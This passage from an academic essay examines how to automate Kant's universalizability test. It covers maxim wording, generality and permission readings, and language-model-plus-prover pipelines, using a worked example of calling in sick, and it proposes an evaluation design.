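A designer can look for the source of a wrong verdict by first correcting the maxim until it accurately describes the agent's reasons, and then replacing doubtful background facts with true ones. If the verdict is still wrong, the fault is in the test. Bugs in a formalization, such as Singh's axiom that prohibits every well-formed maxim, need a separate check.

| Maxim | Wrong verdict | Source of the error |
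|---|---|---|
| Buying trains and never selling them | condemned | Wording: the purpose is missing |
| Tennis on Sundays at ten, with ten members free | condemned | Wording: a condition is missing |
| Borrowing honestly, on Olson's premises | condemned | Background fact: one lie ends all trust |
| Jan's training, on the premise Edge | condemned | Background fact: training works only against the untrained |
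| Karli's training, with the true times | condemned | The test |
| Paying on time to get free credit | condemned | The test |
| Robbing the woman in white, by a thief who would rob anyone | passed | Wording: the conditions are not his real ones |
| Killing out of revenge | passed | The test, on the practical reading |

### Making the maxim more general

The standard Kantian reply, which Sensen finds in O'Neill and Otfried Höffe, is to test only an agent's most general principles. The tennis player's maxim is then to develop her talents, and playing on Sundays at ten is one of many ways to act on it. Kant gives this some support by saying that a practical principle has several practical rules under it. Sensen finds the reply plausible, but notes that Kant often tests much more specific maxims. He also worries that we adjust the procedure to get the results we want, in which case "the Categorical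 Imperative is not our guide".

A program would need a list of purposes ordered from specific ("have a quiet game") to general ("live well"), and a rule for how general a purpose to use. If the purpose is too general, the test no longer considers the act itself. For example, Karli makes a false promise so that she can see the world. Everyone can have that aim, so a test of the aim alone would wrongly pass her false promise.

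The test can also condemn harmless acts when the purpose is too general. Sensen's example is becoming a doctor. If the purpose is to earn a living, then under Olson's law everyone who wants to earn a living practises medicine, and nobody grows food. Korsgaard suggests specifying the features of the profession that the agent wants. The purpose might then be to do work that one is good at and that other people need, which everyone can pursue in different jobs. This makes the purpose more specific, so the rule cannot be to make purposes "as general as possible". A designer who chooses how general to make the purpose in each case, according to which verdict seems right, is making the moral judgment that the program was supposed to make.

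Hooker and Kim's generality requirement avoids this problem because it removes only conditions the agent would act without. The program could test a maxim with 20 conditions by deleting one at a time. This takes 20 predictions about the agent, rather than one for each of over a million subsets, as long as an extra reason never makes the agent less willing to act. The predictions are psychological and not moral judgments. They would show that the maxim of Parfit's thief is too specific if he would be just as willing to rob someone who didn't fit its description.

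They would not expose a thief whose maxim really is that specific. Kahn, in *individual maxim tokens not abstract maxim types*, argues that the categorical imperative applies to individual maxims, not to abstract types. If that is right, a program may correct the thief's account of his maxim, but it may not replace an unusual maxim with a more ordinary one. Olson's format rejects even this thief's maxim if his purpose is simply to have money. Under the resulting law, everyone who wants money robs such a woman, and one wallet does not hold enough for all of them. The doctor's maxim runs into the same problem, because a law without circumstances applies to everyone who shares the purpose.

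### Reading the law as a permission

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the test, everyone in the universalized world acts on the maxim by natural necessity. One could instead imagine a world in which everyone is allowed to act on it. The tennis player's maxim then passes, because all the members are already allowed to play on Sundays at ten and most of them prefer to go to church. Karli is also allowed to train, because Jan is already free to train and doesn't.

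A program using this reading has to predict how many people would use the permission and how others would respond, which is much harder than working out what follows if everyone acts on the maxim. The reading also weakens the case against false promises. If most borrowers would keep repaying out of habit or fear of a lawsuit, lenders would keep lending, and Karli's false promise would get her the money.

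Writing the permission as ∀x P A(x), as in Kroy's principle, does not avoid the predictions, because the formula contains nothing about what people would do.

Although the designer does not have to supply a moral judgment here, the test may still depend on the population's moral judgments. Where people already think an act is permissible, the universalized world is the same as the actual one. If everyone in a country thinks tax fraud is acceptable but few people commit it, a fraud that works would pass the test.

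### Treating failure as a presumption

Herman proposed in the 1990s that failing the test creates a presumption against acting on a maxim, which the agent can rebut with good enough reasons. In a later lecture, *Duty and Deontology*, she questions the idea that an agent who has found the right answer to one choice has nothing more to do morally until the next choice. She treats duty as a principle for deliberating about values.

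A presumption is easy to write as a default rule:

M fails the test : nothing rebuts the presumption / M is impermissible

A program can check the justification quickly if the list of rebuttals is fixed and the set of facts is finite. In a richer language, the check runs into the usual computational problems of default reasoning.

The difficulty is deciding which rebuttals belong on the list. Karli can rebut the presumption against training by pointing out that Jan agreed to race her under rules that allow it. A murderer might reply that his rival had insulted him. The program must accept the first rebuttal and reject the second, but the universalizability test provides no basis for distinguishing them. This reply therefore relies on moral judgment more openly than the others, which at least lets critics inspect the list. It also doesn't prevent false negatives, because a killer whose maxim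 passes the test has no presumption to rebut.

Sensen's own solution has a similar drawback. He reads Kant as forbidding people to exempt themselves from a rule they regard as "objectively necessary". The tennis player does not think that everyone must go to church, and the athlete does not think that everyone must be average, so neither claims such an exemption. A program would first need a way to identify which rules are necessary. Sensen derives them from non-moral facts about what finite human beings need and from the moral premise that everyone must be treated as having equal, high importance.

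## Language models as the source of maxims and background facts

In the systems described so far, a person writes each maxim and most of the background facts by hand. This limits the systems to a few textbook cases and lets designers choose wording that gives the verdict they expect. A language model could write maxims and facts for any situation described in ordinary English.

Singh sketches such a system under the name "ethics engine". An input parser turns a dilemma into a maxim, the Kantian test evaluates it, and an output parser turns the judgment into a prescription for action. Singh built only the test. With a language model at both ends, the pipeline would have five steps:

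1. A language model reads a description of a situation and writes the agent's maxim.
2. The model lists the non-moral facts that determine what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim.
3. The model translates the maxim and the facts into logic.
4. A program constructs the universal law. A prover then looks for a contradiction, and a model finder looks for a situation without one.
5. A language model explains the result in words.

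As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that carries out all five steps.

Singh's example is a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. The input parser has to identify the hospital as relevant and include it in the maxim. Even if it does, the verdict under the practical reading depends only on whether bombing such factories would still help end the war if everyone did it. Civilian deaths affect the verdict only if a background fact connects them to the length of the war.

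### Can a language model choose the relevant facts?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objects that Kant's test can judge a finished maxim but cannot determine which facts belong in it. Sanwoolu (2025) replies in *Kantian Deontology for AI* that people solve this problem with practical judgment. For example, someone who promised $5,000 under duress would add an exception for such promises to the maxim "always keep promises."

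Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have a functional equivalent of this judgment. A transformer uses the surrounding words to interpret each word in a text, so it can interpret "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares this to the way judgment places a particular case under a general concept. But the comparison shows only that a model can use context to interpret words, and the moral relevance of the facts can be unclear even when the words describing them are clear.

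Sanwoolu also tried the idea on Google's Gemini, asking for the maxim of Harry, who "baked bread in an inefficient oven". Gemini's first answer was a maxim of using the oven although it wastes energy, which it said could not be universalized. Sanwoolu then asked for other possible maxims, and Gemini gave three:

- Harry uses whatever appliances he has, however inefficient they are. This probably fails.
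- Harry uses this oven because he cannot afford a better one. This may pass or fail, depending on the wording.
- Harry uses the oven this once and will work towards a more sustainable solution. This is more likely to pass.

Sanwoolu takes the point about cost as evidence that Gemini can simulate sensitivity to morally relevant facts. But the description contains nothing about Harry's income or plans. Gemini generated reasons he might have had, and the verdict depended on which one it used. A pipeline should have Harry supply his reason for using the oven, or give a separate verdict for each possible maxim. Sanwoolu also points out that Gemini's argument was based on the bad consequences of wasting energy, which is not how a Kantian would argue.

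To improve on this, Sanwoolu suggests training a model on the behaviour of a Kantian agent using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its actions. Somebody would first have to decide how a Kantian agent would act in each case. A model trained on those decisions might just learn the verdicts, which would make the universalization test redundant.

Experiments have found mixed results on how well models identify relevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with lay people on two sets of 12 moral scenarios. On the first set, which came from published research, four of the models were better than the lay people at identifying the morally relevant features. On the second set, which consisted of new scenarios with irrelevant details added and morally loaded words removed, three of the six models were worse than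 the lay people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, and its estimated score implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the researchers selected the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer.

Those models are now old, and Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic about newer ones. They asked models to list the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and compared their lists with philosophers' lists. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three frontier models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2%, so the measure may not be very demanding.

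Listing considerations is also a different task from writing a maxim. In another comparison, Zhu and Lazar counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers listed, and found 2.26 times as many from the models. The extra points may be good, but a maxim that included them all would describe a situation so rare that almost anything could pass the test.

### Existing combinations of language models and provers

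The closest existing system checks moral explanations but has no universalization test. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) connects language models to Isabelle through LogiKEy. It extends the framework from *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), by Xin Quan and colleagues. In 2024, Quan and colleagues had used a symbolic solver to refine language models' ethical explanations.

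The input consists of premises, a conclusion, and an explanation of how the conclusion follows, all in English. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model translates the input into a chosen logic.
2. The system checks the syntax and confirms that the premises do not contradict one another.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation. The system repeats this up to three times.

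Farjami and colleagues compared first-order logic, standard deontic logic and two dyadic deontic logics, including the one by Carmo and Jones that Singh used. They tested the logics on 103 cases, 47 of which involve reasoning typical of bioethics. The best combination was GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, which produced a valid explanation in 80 cases (77.67%).

The conclusion is part of the system's input, so this figure does not measure how often the system reaches the right moral verdict. In one case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the system has to prove "You ought to give this treatment". When the proof in standard deontic logic failed, GPT-4o added a rule that one ought to give the treatment if its life-saving benefit is the main consideration and the reason against it no longer counts. In Carmo and Jones's logic, it added that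 the obligation to promote the patient's wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

Such additions are reasonable when the task is to complete an explanation, but in a Kantian pipeline they would amount to entering the verdict as a premise. Even if the model could add only non-moral facts, it could probably make most maxims fail the test by adding facts until the prover found a contradiction. After a failed proof, the model should therefore be allowed to correct syntax errors but not change the facts.

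The consistency check in step 2 is worth copying, although Singh's axioms would pass it, so it does not catch every vacuous proof.

Other recent work covers parts of the pipeline. *DeonticBench* (2026) tests how well language models reason about existing rules, and includes a reference program in the logic programming language Prolog for every case. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) studies language models that translate general reasoning problems into languages such as answer set programming, so that a solver can find the answer.

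For the first step, a designer could adapt a prompt from *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) that has a model turn a scenario and a moral value into a general precept mentioning no specific participants. The designer would have to remove the moral value from the prompt, since a maxim should describe only what the agent plans to do and why.

*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) includes a measure of "universalizability", meaning that a model applies its principles consistently across contexts. This is closer to Gensler's axiom about similar cases than to Kant's test.

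### Calling in sick

Suppose Karli is healthy, wants a day off and has no holiday left, so she plans to tell her employer that she is ill. A language model might write her maxim as "when I am healthy, want a day off and have no holiday left, I will say that I am ill, in order to get a paid day off". The translation needs four predicates:

- C(x): x is healthy, wants a day off and has no holiday left.
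- A(x): x tells their employer that they are ill.
- G(x): x gets a paid day off.
- N(x): x's employer asks x for a doctor's note.

The universal law U is ∀x ( C(x) → A(x) ). Suppose the model supplies two background facts:

- Suspicion: U → ∀x ( A(x) → N(x) ). If everyone in Karli's position says that they are ill, employers ask everyone who says so for a note.
- Notes: ∀x ( C(x) ∧ N(x) → ¬G(x) ). Healthy people whose employers ask for a note do not get a paid day off.

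The corrected version of Singh's test then gives the following result:

1. Suppose the universal law holds and Karli is in these circumstances. She therefore says that she is ill.
2. By Suspicion, her employer asks her for a note.
3. By Notes, she does not get a paid day off.

The test also requires the universalized world to be possible and the plan to work in some other world. Two worlds are enough to show this. Karli and her colleague Tom are in the same circumstances in both. In the first, both say they are ill, and neither gets a paid day off. In the second, only Karli says she is ill, and she gets the day off. Her maxim therefore fails, and the output might be "If everyone in your position did this, employers would ask for doctor's notes, and you would not get your paid day off".

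A small change at any of the steps that the language model carries out could reverse this verdict:

| What changes | New version | Why the maxim now passes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "to spend the day at the beach" | Karli can go to the beach without being paid |
| Act | "I will say that I can't come in" | Suspicion covers only people who say that they are ill |
| Circumstances | "and my best friend is getting married that day" | Too few people are in this position to make employers suspicious |
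| Background fact | The law makes employers pay for the first three days without a note | Universal lying would not stop the payments |
| Translation | "Employers ask for notes" becomes "some employers ask for notes" | Karli's employer may not be one of them |

The new purpose, act and circumstances could all accurately describe the same plan. Hooker and Kim's generality requirement would remove the wedding from her maxim if Karli would also call in sick for a concert, but it would not determine whether her purpose is the pay or the beach.

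All five changes turn a failure into a pass. A prohibition depends on every step of the derivation, so a mistake is more likely to remove a prohibition than to create one. Such a pipeline would therefore probably be too permissive more often than too strict.

Mistakes in the other direction are still possible. Singh discusses critics who say that Kant's test condemns a man who marries another man to spend his life with him, because no more children would be born if all men did this. Kantians often reply that the maxim should be "when I love a man, I will marry him", which passes. On the practical reading, the first wording should pass too, since the couple could still spend their lives together if no more children were born.

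But Singh's argument about the sleepless mother would also condemn the first wording. Just as her own mother could have killed her under the universal law, a man might never have been born if men had always married men. A language model could include the agent's own birth among the background facts for the mother and omit it for the couple. Most people would agree with both verdicts, but the difference between them would have no principled basis.

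### Proof search, translation or facts?

Proof search is no longer the main obstacle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports that a language model translated the point-set topology in a standard textbook into Isabelle and proved the results. In 24 active days, the model produced 85,472 lines containing 806 lemmas, theorems and corollaries. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), AI agents work with Isabelle interactively, editing files, inspecting the state of a proof and calling automatic provers. The argument about calling in sick takes three short steps, so proving it should be easy by comparison.

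Translation is harder to check. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) calls it a fundamental challenge to test automatically whether a formula means the same as the original sentence. One prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) separates translation from proof search. The model must translate an argument into Isabelle and write "sorry" in place of the proof, which makes Isabelle accept the conclusion without one.

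In a mathematics textbook, people often notice a mistranslated definition because it makes later theorems false or trivial. A single maxim has no later theorems, but a designer could create a similar check by adding simple consequences that a correct translation should have. For example, somebody who really is ill and has a note should still be able to get a paid day off.

Progress in mathematics helps least with the background facts, because a theorem in topology does not depend on how employers would react to universal lying. A language model's training data includes a great deal about how employers behave now, but Suspicion concerns a world that nobody has observed. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) prompts a model to describe scenarios without evaluative words such as "justified" or "unfair". A similar instruction in the second step could help keep moral judgments out of the background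 facts, although it would not make the facts true or complete.

The need for facts also makes it harder to extend the test to thousands of maxims. Singh argues that Kantian ethics needs much less data than consequentialism, because an act is represented the same way whether it affects one person or a million. This holds for the maxim itself, but predicting what would happen if everyone acted on it can take a lot of knowledge. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a 2022 paper on moral psychology, describes universalization in people as slow thinking that needs a lot of information. The more statements a verdict depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If a model gets each of ten statements right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

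A designer testing many maxims also has to decide whether to reuse background facts. If the language model writes new facts for each maxim, they may conflict between tests, with employers demanding notes in one and believing everyone in another. A shared collection would prevent this, but a single contradiction in it could make every maxim fail. It is probably best to keep a shared collection, select the facts relevant to each maxim before running the test, and use a model finder to confirm that the selected facts are consistent.

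### How to evaluate a pipeline

Kant's own examples would be a poor test for a language model, which has probably read his verdicts and many defences of them. It could supply whatever facts Kantians usually cite. A better evaluation would have four parts:

- New cases: 400 everyday maxims in 200 pairs, each containing a wrong maxim and an acceptable one that depend on the same facts. Calling in sick when healthy could be paired with calling in sick when ill. As in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, the descriptions should include irrelevant details and avoid words such as "steal" that give away the answer.
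- Independent labels: Kant scholars judge whether each maxim fails a stated version of the test, and a separate group judges whether the act is wrong. Neither group sees the program's answers. The first set of labels measures whether the program runs the test correctly, and the second measures whether the test gives good verdicts. Cases on which the labellers disagree should be scored separately.
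- Paraphrases: five rewordings of each description that leave the facts and the agent's reasons unchanged. A case counts as stable only if all five get the same verdict as the original. If each rewording independently had a 95% chance of keeping the verdict, only about 77% of cases would be stable.
- Proof checks: for each prohibition, the tester deletes the universal law and runs the prover again, then restores it and deletes the background facts instead. The prohibition should disappear both times. Singh's proof about lying would have failed this check. A person also needs to check that none of the facts is a moral judgment.

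Paraphrases are worth testing because earlier research, cited by Kilov and colleagues, reversed language models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 finding that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

The program should be able to return "prohibited", "no contradiction given these facts" or "undecided", and the evaluation should report false positives and false negatives separately. A single accuracy score would not show whether the program is too permissive, as the sick-day example suggests it is.

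Researchers could find out which step causes the errors by running the same cases in three versions. In the first, people would write the maxims and the facts, and the language model would only translate them. In the second, the model would also write the facts, and in the third, it would write the maxims too. A large drop in accuracy from one version to the next would show that the model does the added task badly.

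The researchers should also ask the language model for verdicts on the same cases without the prover. If these verdicts match the labels as often as the full pipeline's do, the prover has not improved accuracy. The prover would still let people see which facts a prohibition depends on and dispute them.
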